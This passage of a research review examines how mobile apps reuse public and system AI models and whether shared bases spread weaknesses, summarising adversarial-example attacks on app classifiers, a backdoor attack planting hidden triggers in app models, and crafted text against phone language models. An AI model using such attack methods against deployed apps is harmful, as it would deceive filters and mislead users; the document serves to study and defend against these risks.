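Developers can also use a language model of their own choice instead of the system model, either on a server or on the phone. Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025), in *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, studied 149 open-source Android apps that use language models. They found the apps by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for 33 terms such as "gpt" and "llama", then checked the results by hand.

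Of the 149 apps, 132 (89%) called a vendor's model over the internet through the vendor's own interface. The table of vendors lists four apps (less than 3%) under "local model". Others used models such as Meta's Llama, which can run on a phone or a server, so the number that ran a model locally may be slightly higher.

Apps that rely on cloud services also tend to depend on the same suppliers. OpenAI's models were in 111 of the apps (74%) and Google's in 41, with some apps using both. An error in a widely used OpenAI model could affect many of these apps at once, even though none of them would contain a copy of the model.

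These apps differ from the ones most people use. Half had a single contributor, and the median app had eight stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The newest model families the researchers searched for date from 2024, which suggests they collected the apps before Apple opened its model to developers. The study is a reasonable guide to what small developers did then, but not to how many popular apps run a language model on the phone in 2026.

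*Less Is More* describes Palabrita, a word game that offers Google's Gemma 4 E2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B. The Qwen model is a 614-megabyte file for phones with as little as 2 gigabytes of memory. Palabrita's developer, William Oliveira, rejected Gemini Nano because it offered too little control and ran on too few phones.

Developers could end up with the same models without relying on the operating system. Oliveira, for example, used Google's LiteRT-LM software, which runs ready-converted versions of Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama models. Another developer who wanted a model that fits on a phone would be choosing from much the same short list. Two apps with unmodified copies of Gemma 4 E2B would have identical weights, just like two apps with the same public image model.

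In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues use the Gemma 4 models for phones to illustrate a move towards running language models on the device. Neither that example nor Palabrita, a single app by one developer, shows how many apps now contain a copy of Gemma, and the number is still unclear.

### Who can repair a shared flaw

A flaw in a system model affects every app that uses it. Strangers may find such a flaw easier to exploit than one in an image classifier, because a language model summarises emails, messages and web pages that other people write. Agyemang and colleagues describe three types of attacker, and consider the type who can only send such content to be the weakest but also the one that matters most for features people see. They tested the system models one at a time, so their results don't show how often the same crafted text would work in several unrelated apps.

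The company that supplies the model can also repair it for all those apps at once. Apple has released three versions of its language model since iOS 26.0. When a person updates the system, every app that calls the model gets the new version without any work by its developer. Google updates Gemini Nano through AICore in a similar way.

An image backbone copied into an app changes only when the developer releases an update and people install it. The 334 iPhone apps with models in Hu's study came from 297 developers, so a flaw common to all of them would have needed up to 297 separate repairs. Hau and colleagues cite an earlier study of Android apps in which developers consistently kept only 15.52% of third-party libraries up to date, partly for fear of breaking working code. That figure is for code libraries, but a model inside an SDK usually reaches an app through the same kind of update.

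A system model is therefore preferable to copies of the same public model in unrelated apps. Either way, one flaw can affect many apps, but the phone's maker can fix a system model for all of them. The advantage is less clear when developers have retrained their copies, because a flaw in the base model may not affect every copy. If every app had a truly different model, a single flaw would do much less damage, and central repair would matter less.

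An app can use Google's face detector through Google Play Services or bundle its own copy. Google can replace the copy that Google Play Services manages, but a bundled copy stays the same until the app's next update.

Central repair works only if people install the update, and a phone that stays on iOS 26.3 keeps the older language model. Apple also has to decide that a model needs replacing. Agyemang and colleagues found that four of the six message-filter files on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were identical to files in iOS 26.1, so any weakness in those four had remained through several versions of iOS.

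An update to the shared model can also cause problems in many apps on the same day. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to test their prompts on the old and new models and check for unexpected differences. If the new model works badly, developers can't keep an app on the old one. An Apple designer explained in *Use different model in foundation model* that the device type and system version determine which on-device model an app gets. Developers can only change the prompt or switch to a different model. Oliveira, who controlled the models in his own app, replaced Gemma 3 1B with Qwen3 0.6B in less than eight hours.

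## Why the studies give such different percentages

Researchers could measure reuse only among the models they could extract from apps, and even for those, the published shares range from 4% to 88%. The table has a separate row for each test a study used.

| Study | Date of apps | Apps sampled | Apps with models | Models | Test | Compared with | Share reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Sept 2018 | 16,500 | 71 opened, of 211 | 176 | None | – | Not measured |
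| Sun and colleagues | Probably 2019 | 46,753 | 1,468 | 6,522 | Same file | Encrypted models in other apps | 78% of encrypted models |
| Huang and colleagues | Probably 2020 | 62,822 | 101 | 267 | Similar structure | Other app models | 88% of all |
| | | | | | Identical weights | Other app models | 80% of all |
| | | | | | Similar structure | 91 TensorFlow Hub models | 51% of the 85 not from Google's framework |
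| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | 16,653 | 342 | 1,666 | Same file | Other app models | 81% of all |
| | | | | | At least 20% of weights identical | Other app models | 9% of non-duplicates |
| | | | | | At most three layers different | Other app models | 4% of non-duplicates |
| Huang and Chen | 2022 or earlier | 63,112 | 394 | 1,345 | Similar structure | Public models | 25% of the 225 not from Google's framework |
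| Hu and colleagues | Up to Sept 2022 | 2,907 (iOS) | 334 | 1,883 | Identical layers and weights | Android version of the same app | 18% of all |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* | Not given | 38,387 | 66 | 89 | Not given | Not given | "Most" |

The 88% and the 4% differ because the two teams counted different things, divided by different totals and searched different apps. The teams probably downloaded their apps within about a year of each other, and app developers did not change their habits that much in a year.

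### Four results from the same 100 models

An invented example shows how much the first two choices matter. Suppose researchers extract 100 models from a group of apps:

- Seventy came with a face-detection SDK that puts the same two files into 35 apps.
- Two are a public image network with only the final layer retrained.
- Ten started from the same public network, but their developers trained every layer, so all the weights differ a little from the published ones.
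- Eighteen are unrelated to each other, to the rest and to any public model.

| What the researchers look for | Models found | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same structure as another model in the group | 82 | All 100 | 82% |
| An exact copy of another model in the group | 70 | All 100 | 70% |
| Nearly the same structure as the public network | 12 | The 30 that did not come with the SDK | 40% |
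| At most three layers different from another model in the group | 2 | The 32 different files left after removing repeats | 6% |

The last figure would fall to zero if the two lightly retrained models came from different public networks, because neither would then closely resemble a model in another app. Researchers who compared the two models with the public networks would still detect the reuse in both.

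In this example, 82 models contain weights that someone else trained, which happens to match the first row. If the ten developers in the third group had copied only the public design and trained it from random weights, 72 models would contain such weights, but all four percentages would stay the same.

### Putting the real studies on the same footing

The real studies also give much closer percentages when their tests and totals match. Counting exact copies among all the models, Huang and colleagues found 80% and Almeida and colleagues found 81%. *Automation Slicing*, the 2022 study of about 15,000 popular apps, reports 79%.

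The low figures are also similar. Six of the 85 models that Huang's team compared with TensorFlow Hub (7%) had more than 95% of their layers unchanged from a public model. In MobileNetV1, this threshold allows at most three changed layers, the same limit that Almeida's team used to get 4%. The match is rough, because Huang's team compared apps' models with public models and Almeida's compared them with each other, and both percentages come from very few models.

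The studies report similar shares of exact copies partly because of one supplier, Google. Its vision framework accounts for 68% of the models in Huang's collection, and a Google package may account for about 71% of Almeida's. A study of apps with a different mix of SDKs could find a very different share.

The percentage depends as much on which models are included in the total as on the test used. The 43 app models that resembled a TensorFlow Hub model are 51% of the 85 that didn't come from Google's framework, but only 16% of all 267. Later papers can easily omit this distinction when they repeat the result. Hu and colleagues, for example, repeated the doubtful 61% without mentioning that it excluded two-thirds of the models.

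Counting apps instead of models changes the result too: in Huang and Chen's study, 25% of models became 46% of apps.

The studies also use the name "parametric similarity" for different tests. In 2021, it meant the longest unbroken run of identical layers. Hu's team instead added up all the identical layers in the matching parts of the two networks, whether or not they were consecutive. If a developer changes only the fifth and last layers of a ten-layer network, the old formula gives 0.4 and the new one 0.8.

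### Which apps the researchers searched

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of apps affects the percentage, because they used the same tool and test on three stores. The share of encrypted models that appeared in more than one app ranged from 25% on Google Play to 81% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The many apps from 360 Mobile Assistant raised the overall figure to 78%.

The Google Play studies also sampled apps of differing popularity. Models were much rarer in Huang's wide sample than among Almeida's top-chart apps. For their iOS study, Hu and colleagues also searched 26,346 Android apps and found models in 423 (1.6%).

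Choosing image-related categories probably affected the result less than one might expect, because 90% of the models Almeida's team found processed images even though the team did not favour those categories. The studies differed more in what the image models did. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack*, 40 of the 89 models (45%) were image classifiers, compared with seven of the 1,666 in Almeida's popular apps (0.4%). Fine-tuning usually means retraining the end of a public classifier, so researchers who include many less popular apps are likely to find a larger share of fine-tuned models.

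These percentages exaggerate the difference, however. The 38,387 less popular apps contained 40 classifiers, about one per thousand apps, and the 16,653 popular apps contained seven, about 0.4 per thousand. Classifiers were therefore only about two and a half times as common among the less popular apps. They made up a tiny share of the models in the popular apps mainly because those apps contained so many other models, mostly detectors.

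### Models that escape counting

All the studies miss some models, and these gaps don't all bias the results in the same direction. The most obvious gaps are encrypted models and models in custom formats. In the Android versions of the apps that Hu and colleagues studied, 276 of 1,642 models (17%) were in custom formats. Some came from SDKs such as SenseTime's, and others were compressed or disguised. Leaving out a vendor's models probably makes exact copies look rarer than they are, at least in Chinese stores. The effect on the share of models with a public base is unknown, because a vendor may have built its encrypted model from a public one.

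Models that reach the phone separately, from a developer's own server or through Google Play Services, also fall outside the count.

A third group of apps has no model file because a deep-learning compiler has turned the network's operations and weights into machine code. Researchers who search for model files will miss these apps, and a search for frameworks may miss them too. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool that reverses this compilation. Its developers tested it on 96 networks that they had compiled from 12 common designs. For the 88 with unrounded weights, the tool recovered nearly identical networks, which researchers could compare with public ones. For the eight with rounded weights, it learned replacement weights that made the network behave similarly, so a test for identical weights would miss any public model they were based on. The experiment used known networks, so it doesn't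 show how many apps contain compiled models.

Apps in general are also becoming harder to analyse. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era*, a survey by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites a study that found a 13% increase in disguised code on Google Play over the past decade, and describes commercial services that encrypt an app's code and unpack it when the app starts. Fourteen of the top 100 Google Play apps use React Native, a tool for writing one app for several systems, which puts much of the app's logic in a form that traditional analysis tools were not designed to read. A model file may still be readable in such an app, but researchers will find it harder to tell whether the app ever runs it.

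If developers fine-tune all the weights of a public model, a test for identical weights misses the source, even when researchers have the files. Researchers could instead measure how close the weights are to the published ones. Fine-tuning usually changes weights in small steps, so most should stay close to their original values, whereas a network trained from random weights would be unlikely to end up near them. The studies in the table that describe a weight test required exact matches, so they probably undercounted models derived from public ones.

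### Counting phones instead of apps

The studies count each app or model once, regardless of how many people have it. Suppose 300 apps, each with a million installations, use a lightly retrained MobileNet, and one app with 600 million installations uses a network trained from scratch. More than 99% of the apps depend on the public model, but those apps account for only a third of the installations.

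Downloads of real apps also vary this much. In 2018, Xu and colleagues found that the median app with deep learning had 5 million downloads, compared with 100,000 for other apps. Almeida's study partly accounts for popularity by focusing on top apps, but each app in a chart counts equally, whatever its rank.

Weighting by installations could raise or lower the share with a public base. Some of the ten MobileNet-based models that Huang and colleagues attacked came from very large Chinese companies, including a product identifier in the shopping app Taobao, a road-condition model in Tencent Map and a flower identifier in Baidu's image app. But the two models closest to the public base, at 97% and 98%, came from apps that identify Pokémon and skin cancers, which probably have far fewer users. Weighting might therefore increase the share with some public weights while reducing the share that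 are nearly complete copies. Google Play's download figures would not settle this, because most people in China get their apps elsewhere.

### Studies published since 2024

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack*, published in January 2025, contains the most direct recent statement about the use of public base models. It presents BARWM, an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a model so that the model gives wrong answers for pictures containing the trigger. To find realistic targets, the researchers extracted 80 TFLite and 9 TensorFlow models from apps on Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant. They report that "most" of the 89 were fine-tuned from MobileNet V1 or V2.

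"Most" in BARWM implies at least 45 models, or 51%. In the 2021 study, only 30 of the 85 models outside Google's framework (35%) closely matched a model from the MobileNet family. BARWM doesn't give a count, a similarity threshold or a reference set, so the difference may come from how it identified fine-tuning.

They may also have left out SDK copies. Their list of tasks includes no face detection, although Google's vision models made up two-thirds of the earlier collection from similar app categories. If they did leave out SDK copies, "most" refers to much the same kind of group as the earlier study's 85 models.

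The apps may be much older than the paper. The paper cites web pages from 2021 for TFLite and TensorFlow Hub, and one of its models checks for rotten fruit, like one in Huang's collection. The two collections could even share some models.

Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, looked for AI of any kind in Android apps, including calls to a server. They sampled 3,819 apps released between 2019 and 2023 whose descriptions suggested AI features. A program extracted names from each app's code and files, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, judged which of them indicated AI. This identified 1,366 AI apps, against 603 for an older tool based on fixed rules. (The paper's abstract claims 242% more, but 1,366 is 127% more than 603.)

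The result shows how many AI apps a keyword search can miss, but not how many are built on the same public model. Of the 11,081 AI-related items, 644 were model files, and most of the rest were software packages and functions. Liu and colleagues sorted the items by task and did not compare the models' weights. Their method can also overlook a model when the app has no other sign of AI. In a check of 382 known AI apps, it rejected four because the only sign of AI it found was file names ending in ".model".

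The results already described from *DeMistify* (2024) and *THEMIS* (2025) concern whether outsiders can extract models, not how many models share a public base.

Huang and Chen's 2022 study is the latest in the table that has a usable count of matches with a public repository. *LLMAID* and the BARWM study provide no new count, and Hu's team did not report one for its iOS models.

### The best-supported range

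Among Android image models that developers chose themselves, the best-supported estimate is that 25% to 51% have nearly the same structure as a public model. The lower figure comes from the larger collection (225 models) and the higher one from the smaller (85). The two collections probably overlap, so the figures can't be treated as independent. There is much weaker evidence that models share most of their weights with a public model. About 7% of the 85 models were found to do so, which is probably too low because further training hides inheritance.

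The finding that about 80% of all readable models are exact copies is better supported, since three collections give nearly the same figure. But that figure mostly measures how often developers add a vendor's ready-made feature.

Both estimates rest on apps collected between about 2020 and 2022, so they are four to six years old.

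## Do models built on a public base inherit its weaknesses?

In four studies from 2021 and 2022, researchers used altered pictures to try to fool models taken from Android apps. The attacks in two of the studies started from the public base. Those in the other two did not use it and still fooled many of the apps, so the role of the base is harder to judge than the headline results suggest.

### Ten apps and eleven methods

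In the 2021 comparison with TensorFlow Hub, Huang and colleagues also attacked ten of the app models based on MobileNet. For each one, they found ten suitable pictures on the internet, such as ten different plants for a plant identifier. They used each of eleven methods to alter the pictures to fool the public model most similar to the app's model, then tested the altered pictures on the app's model. They counted an attempt as successful if the app's model got the altered picture wrong and two researchers could not tell that it had changed.

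They then repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen public model in place of the right one. The average success rate was 0.23 with the right base and 0.07 with a random base. With ten pictures and eleven methods, there were 110 attempts per app, so these rates mean an average of about 25 and 8 successes per app.

| App (task) | Similarity to public base | Successes with right base | Successes with random base | Difference |
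|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Doctor (skin cancers) | 98% | 63 | 34 | 29 |
| My Pokemon (Pokémon) | 97% | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Bei Ke (scenes) | 81% | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| QQ Browser (plants) | 75% | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Image Checker (ImageNet categories) | 48% | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Taobao (products) | 47% | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Baidu Image (flowers) | 47% | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| iQIYI (actors) | 46% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Tencent Map (road conditions) | 45% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
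| Fresh Fruits (spoiled fruit) | 30% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All ten | | 248 of 1,100 | 74 of 1,100 | 174 |

Attacks using the right base did better than attacks using a random one for every app, which is the most solid result of the experiment. Across the 110 combinations of app and method, the right base did better in 71, equally well in 38 and worse in one. Neither attack fooled the app in 26 of the 38 ties, so the paper's claim that the right base did at least as well in 99% of combinations is less impressive than it sounds.

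### Testing the 0.93 correlation

Across ten apps, Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between how similar an app's model is to its base and the success rate of attacks that use that base (a correlation of 1 would put all ten points on a rising straight line). They conclude that the more closely a model resembles its base, the more vulnerable it is.

However, success with a random base also rises with similarity, with a correlation of 0.86. Attacks using a random base fooled only the four apps with the highest similarity. The two closest to the public model, My Pokemon and Palm Doctor, were the easiest to fool with either kind of base. Part of the 0.93 correlation therefore comes from some apps being easy to fool in general.

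The last column of the table removes that part. The correlation between similarity and the difference is still fairly strong at 0.77, but with only ten apps the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.94, so the true relationship could be weak.

The differences also don't rise smoothly with similarity. For four apps the right base added 28 or 29 successes, and for the other six it added between 4 and 14. Image Checker is in the upper group although its listed similarity is only 48%. Its model appears to be an unmodified public one, so its similarity should have been close to 100%. Correcting that one value raises the correlation between similarity and the difference to 0.95. Correcting a data point after seeing the result can produce a false pattern, but this correction has independent support and is consistent with the researchers' conclusion.

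If Image Checker really is an exact copy, pictures that fool the original network should nearly always fool it too, yet only 29 of 110 attempts succeeded. One reason may be that the researchers worked on a 32-bit version, while the app's file has 8-bit weights. They also counted an attempt as a failure if they could see the change to the picture, which would lower the success rate for every app.

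The random-base results for the top two apps look odd as well. For My Pokemon, each of the eleven methods succeeded on exactly two of the ten pictures. For Palm Doctor, ten methods succeeded on three pictures and the other succeeded on four. The methods change a picture in different ways, so the most likely explanation is that each app misread the same two or three pictures every time, perhaps before anyone altered them. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers checked that the apps classified the original pictures correctly. With two pictures left out for My Pokemon and three for Palm Doctor, the right base succeeded in 32% and 39% of the remaining attempts, much closer to the 26% for Image Checker and 28% for Bei Ke.

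Subtracting the random-base result could also remove too much. A randomly chosen public image model was probably trained on ImageNet, like MobileNet. Networks trained on the same pictures may share some weak points, and an app that keeps nearly all of MobileNet would keep those too. If so, some of the 34 random-base successes against Palm Doctor also come from inherited weaknesses, which trace back to the training pictures rather than to one particular set of weights.

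Sorting the ten apps by similarity also gives exactly the same order as sorting them by success with the right base, even though five of the apps lie within about three percentage points of each other. With ten pictures per app, noise should have disturbed that order. The match may be luck, but this is hard to check because of the doubts about how the researchers calculated the similarity scores.

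Even if the pattern is real, the experiment can't show whether it comes from the base's weights or its design. The right base shares both with the app's model, while a random base usually shares neither. Separating the two would have required a third attack using a MobileNet trained from random weights. If that attack had worked as well as the one using the published MobileNet, the apps would share a weakness of the design, and a model trained from scratch with that design would have it too.

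### Where the 71.7% comes from

A year later, in *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen used a stronger method. A picture altered to confuse MobileNet about its 1,000 ImageNet categories may have no effect on an app that classifies moles, so they built a stand-in for each app's model. They took the public base, froze the same layers that the app's developer seemed to have frozen, and trained the result to distinguish one of the app's categories from another, using pictures that the app's own model had classified correctly. They then altered pictures to fool the stand-in.

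With this method, the researchers fooled 38 (71.7%) of the 53 apps whose models closely matched a public one. That is a third of the 114 apps that had models other than Google's unmodified ones, and about a tenth of all 394 apps with TFLite models. They did not attack the 280 apps that contained only Google's unmodified models, although those apps have the most in common with one another.

It is also unclear how thoroughly each of the 38 apps failed, because Huang and Chen report no minimum success rate. They count an attack as successful if altered pictures from the chosen category deceived the app and people did not notice the change.

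The other 15 apps may still be vulnerable. The researchers give two reasons why the attacks failed. Some apps had no file listing the model's categories, so the attack had no category to target. For rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer, there were too few pictures to train a substitute model. Neither reason depends on how robust the model is, so the 71.7% mostly measures how often the researchers could get what they needed for an attack.

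Each of the 38 successful attacks required its own stand-in model, trained for one app. The results therefore show a general method for attacking apps that reuse public models, but not that a picture made to fool one of the 38 apps would fool any of the others.

### Retraining more of the backbone

The laboratory tests in the same paper are better evidence on inheritance, because Huang and Chen built the victim models themselves and changed one thing at a time. They started from MobileNetV2 and trained it to recognise 102 kinds of flower, retraining a different number of backbone layers for each version. They attacked each version with 50 altered pictures of bougainvillea, using only pictures that the model had classified correctly, which avoids one of the doubts about the 2021 experiment.

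They compared two stand-in models. One learned to tell bougainvillea from an arbitrary flower, and the other learned to tell it from anthurium, the flower the victim model most often confused with bougainvillea.

| Backbone layers retrained | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in trained with an arbitrary flower | 36% | 52% | 54% | 50% | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| Stand-in trained with the most confused flower | 48% | 58% | 62% | 56% | 66% | 60% | 62% |

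Retraining part of the backbone did not protect the model from this attack. The attack's success rate rose when the first ten layers were trainable and stayed roughly level beyond that. This makes sense because the attacker reads the app's file, sees which layers changed and retrains the same ones in the stand-in. The result is also weak evidence about inheritance, since the stand-in learns from the app's outputs as well as from the public base.

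The earlier method is a more direct test because the attacker uses only the public base. Its success rate was 22% with the whole backbone frozen and 12% after retraining, but this is weak evidence that inheritance fades as the weights move away from the published ones. With 50 pictures, the drop was from 11 successes to 6. The paper also reports three more results for the same attack on the same frozen flower model, all 14%, so two runs of one test differed by almost as much as the frozen and retrained models did.

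Other factors mattered at least as much as the number of frozen layers. When the MobileNetV2 backbone was entirely frozen, so that every model inherited exactly the same layers, the base-only attack fooled a model that recognizes everyday objects 6% of the time, the flower model 14% and a traffic-sign model 34%. For flower models built on two larger public networks, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, the rates were 4% and 6%. The number of layers a developer froze is therefore a poor guide to how easily a base-only attack will fool the app.

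Results from three of the real apps support the same conclusion. For each app, Huang and Chen report their method's success rate and its improvement over the earlier, base-only method, so the earlier method's rate can be calculated.

| App | Backbone layers retrained | With a stand-in | With the public base only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | Apparently all | 94% | About 60% |
| Traffic sign recognition | None | 76% | About 33% |
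| Cash recognition | Last 28 | 56% | About 23% |

The skin cancer app shares no frozen layers with the public model, yet the public model was the best predictor of its mistakes. If depth of retraining mattered most, this app should have been the hardest of the three to fool. Three apps with different tasks can't settle the question, but they suggest that a low weight-similarity score isn't a reliable sign of safety.

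Huang and Chen describe earlier work by other groups in which attackers who knew only a model's backbone, and nothing about its final layer, could attack the model effectively. They add that such attacks work only if the developer left the backbone unchanged.

The main gap is that the laboratory tests stop at 60 retrained layers out of 154, just beyond the 54 that TensorFlow's tutorial unfreezes. They cover what a developer following the standard procedure would do, but they don't include a model with every layer retrained, one trained from scratch on the same flowers, or a random-base comparison like the one in 2021. Without those, nobody can tell how much of the 12% or 14% comes from the public weights and how much any altered picture would achieve.

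### Fooling the same apps without the public base

In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked the same ten apps without looking at their models' structure or weights. They modified each app so that it would run its model on pictures they chose and record the answers. They then trained a substitute model on those pictures and answers until it imitated the app's model, and altered pictures to fool the substitute.

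Cao and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 66.6%, with a range from 35% to 91%. They also ran the 2021 method, which uses the known public base, under the same conditions. Their own method did better on eight of the ten apps, by 37 percentage points on average, and the 2021 method did better on the other two, by about nine points on average. Over all ten apps, their method's advantage was about 28 points, which puts the 2021 method at around 39%. That is well above the 23% that Huang's team had reported, probably because the test conditions were different.

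For the fruit app, Cao and colleagues tried 16 networks as substitutes, in four groups. The group of small networks, which included MobileNetV2, averaged 29%. The VGG networks, a much larger and older design with 20 to 30 times as many weights, averaged 51%. The fruit app's model was derived from MobileNet, so a substitute with a related design had no visible advantage over an unrelated one that could imitate the app more closely. Cao and colleagues report the same trend for the other apps but don't give the figures.

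Imitating an app didn't require much data either. For Baidu's flower identifier, a substitute trained on 367 pictures already produced altered pictures that fooled the app 28% of the time. The success rate levelled off once the substitute agreed with the app on about 85% to 90% of pictures, which took fewer than 700 training pictures.

The apps' weaknesses may still be related to their shared base, because all ten apps used models derived from MobileNet. Cao and colleagues show that an attacker doesn't need to know which base model an app used. To test whether reuse makes apps weaker, they would also have had to attack apps with models trained from scratch and compare the results. Their substitute models also seem to have started as pretrained networks, so they weren't entirely unrelated to the apps' models.

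Cao and colleagues also ran a version of the random-base test with a pretrained network that they had not trained to imitate the app. It fooled five of the ten apps, including all four that a random base had fooled in 2021 (Palm Doctor, My Pokemon, Bei Ke and QQ Browser). They used only pictures that the apps had classified correctly, so errors on the original pictures can't be the whole explanation. These four apps seem easier to fool by any means, and they share the most layers with the public model. They may be easier to fool because they were only lightly retrained, or because their tasks happen to be harder. Two small studies of the same ten apps aren't enough to tell which.

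### A wider sample of app models

The largest of the four studies has no information on which models were built on a public base. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, collected 62,583 apps from Google Play and other stores between May 2020 and October 2021. They found 960 models in 568 of the apps. After removing duplicates, they had 245 different model files and fooled 116 of them (47%).

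Their standard for success was stricter than in the other studies. They took 50 pictures for each of a model's categories and counted the model as defeated only if one attack method worked on at least 80% of them. They let each colour value in a picture change by up to 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. That limit is fairly generous, as Cao and colleagues found that people start to notice some methods' changes at about that size. The 47% may still understate the share of image models that are vulnerable, because the researchers say they tested only image models, and the 245 include some for sound and text.

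The abstract also gives a much lower figure, 6.5%, for the share of models that existing methods can attack directly. Only 21 of the 245 models could be tested without first working out how the app prepares its inputs, and attacks succeeded on 16 of them. The other models needed preparation that standard attack software doesn't do, so the low figure doesn't show that they are robust.

Deng and colleagues attacked most of the models directly, without using the base or a substitute. They tried transferring altered pictures from a substitute to 68 models, and this worked on 12. Cao's substitutes succeeded far more often, although the 80% threshold explains some of the gap.

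The study is sometimes useful as evidence that app models are weak whatever their origin, but it can't show more than that because Deng and colleagues didn't sort the 245 models by whether they came from a public base. MobileNet was the most common design in their collection, so many of the 116 may have had a public base.

The researchers did find exact copies of a model in unrelated apps. A file called Nsfw.pb, which separates sexually explicit pictures from others, was in 19 social and video apps, including HOLLA, with more than 10 million installations. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog so that the model labelled it explicit. Since the apps have the same file, the altered photograph would presumably work on all 19 if they prepare pictures in the same way. This case is stronger than any of the experiments on fine-tuned models, because it doesn't depend on a weakness surviving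 retraining. However, the change to the dog picture was large, at up to 36 steps per colour value, and the researchers don't report trying it in all 19 apps.

They also found MTCNN, a well-known public face detector, in 31 apps. To test one of these apps, TrafficPerson, they pasted a small computer-generated patch onto faces and found five patched pictures in which the app no longer detected a face.

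### What rounding and robust training change

Deng and colleagues found rounded weights in 238 of the 587 models that would load outside their apps. They also made rounded versions of 20 app models that had unrounded weights, then attacked both versions of each. The attacks succeeded 5% to 10% less often on the rounded versions.

They attribute most of this to how attackers calculate their changes. Rounding makes it harder to work out which changes to a picture will have the most effect, but the weak points remain. One method that relies less on that calculation lost only 1% to 2%.

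They also found that pictures altered to fool an unrounded model worked poorly on rounded ones, which matters more for reuse. Rounding a retrained model before shipping it may therefore make an app less vulnerable to attacks designed on its public base, even when the developer froze every layer of the backbone. That would also help explain the low success rate for Image Checker in 2021.

Adversarial training made attacks less successful than cleaning up the input pictures did. In adversarial training, a developer adds altered pictures, labeled with the correct answers, to the training examples so that the network learns to ignore the changes. When Deng and colleagues did this for 20 randomly chosen app models, the success rate of attacks fell by 37.5% on average. Cleaning up each picture before it reaches the model, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reduced the success rate by 17%.

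These tests measured how well each model withstood attacks in general. The researchers didn't check whether pictures altered to fool a public base would still fool an app's model after robust training. None of the four studies tested whether a public base with robust training would pass its resistance on to the apps built from it. If it did, Google or another publisher could make thousands of future apps more resistant by retraining one model.

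These studies may also underestimate how often attacks succeed. TFLite files don't support the calculations that the strongest attacks require, so researchers usually design altered images to fool a different network and hope they also fool the app's model. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* describes these indirect attacks as far less effective than direct ones, and argues that earlier findings may therefore understate the harm. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues describe two tools, REOM and TIM, that rebuild an app's model in a form that allows direct attacks.

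Someone with a tool like that no longer needs the public base to attack a single app. The base would still help in attacking many apps at once, since a picture altered to fool only one app's model is less likely to fool another's.

### Who controls the picture

In all four studies, the researchers chose the picture and fed it to the model. A real attacker would have to get the altered picture into someone else's phone. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues note that most adversarial attacks on phone apps, including all those in this section, require the attacker both to control the model's input and to be able to read or change the model file. Reading the file is easy, but the phone's owner normally controls the input. They consider such attacks "impracticable and detectable" once an app is on users' phones.

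The objection is strong for most of the ten apps that Huang's team attacked in 2021, such as those that identify flowers or Pokémon. Tencent Map's road-condition model is the clearest exception, because anyone can put something on a road.

It is weaker for apps that process what other people send or show. A filter for explicit pictures checks pictures from strangers, so the sender controls the input and may want to alter it to get past the filter. The face patch is similar, since people control what is on their own faces. Huang and Chen altered a picture of a 500-rupee note so that an app that reads out banknotes for visually impaired people announced 2,000 rupees. A dishonest customer would gain 1,500 rupees from that mistake.

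These examples show that some attackers have a way in, but not that the attacks would work in practice, because the researchers altered digital files. With a real banknote, the change would have to work in print and in a photo taken by hand, at an angle, in whatever light there is. For the dashcam app Nexar, Deng and colleagues suggest that a driver could put an altered sign on the back of a car to mislead the app in the car behind. Eight of their ten altered pictures fooled Nexar's traffic-light model, but they were tested as image files, not filmed on the road through the windscreen of a moving car.

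The input-control objection applies only to deliberate attacks, not to errors on ordinary photographs that a public base handles badly. The four studies provide no evidence about such errors. Cao's team and Huang and Chen had good reason to discard every picture that an app got wrong even before it was altered, but comparing those errors could have shown whether apps with the same base fail on the same inputs.

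## What would count as a monoculture, and how to measure one

In the experiments on app models, researchers measured how often they could fool each app. Nobody measured how many apps a single altered picture could fool. The worry about reuse combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Many apps contain models built on the same public base.
- An attacker can use that base to fool each of those apps.
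- One input fools many of those apps at once.

Apps have a monoculture of weaknesses only if one input fools many of them. The extraction studies support the claim that apps share a common base, at least for image models in apps from about 2020 to 2022. Huang and Chen's 2022 attack fooled 38 of 53 apps, which supports the claim that individual apps can be fooled. But they crafted the attack separately for each app, so they could have had the same result even if no two apps shared a weakness.

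Apps that do different jobs may not share a single harmful input. A banknote reader, for example, has no right answer for a rose, and its users have no reason to photograph one. An attacker could more plausibly reuse a fixed pattern, adding it to a rose, a banknote or a road sign before the app sees it. A single altered picture makes more sense for apps with the same job, such as the three wildlife identifiers in Hu's iOS study.

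### Monoculture in computer security

Computer security researchers compared software to farm monocultures well before phones ran neural networks. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk, because when most computers run identical software, one method of attack works on most of them.

Experts who met in 2007 to advise the US Air Force reached a more mixed conclusion. The Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports that the effect depends on the type of attack:

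- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture reduces these, because experts can prepare one setup carefully for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- Trust attacks exploit assumptions about which machines are safe to deal with. Variety can make these worse, because one badly protected machine may give access to the rest.

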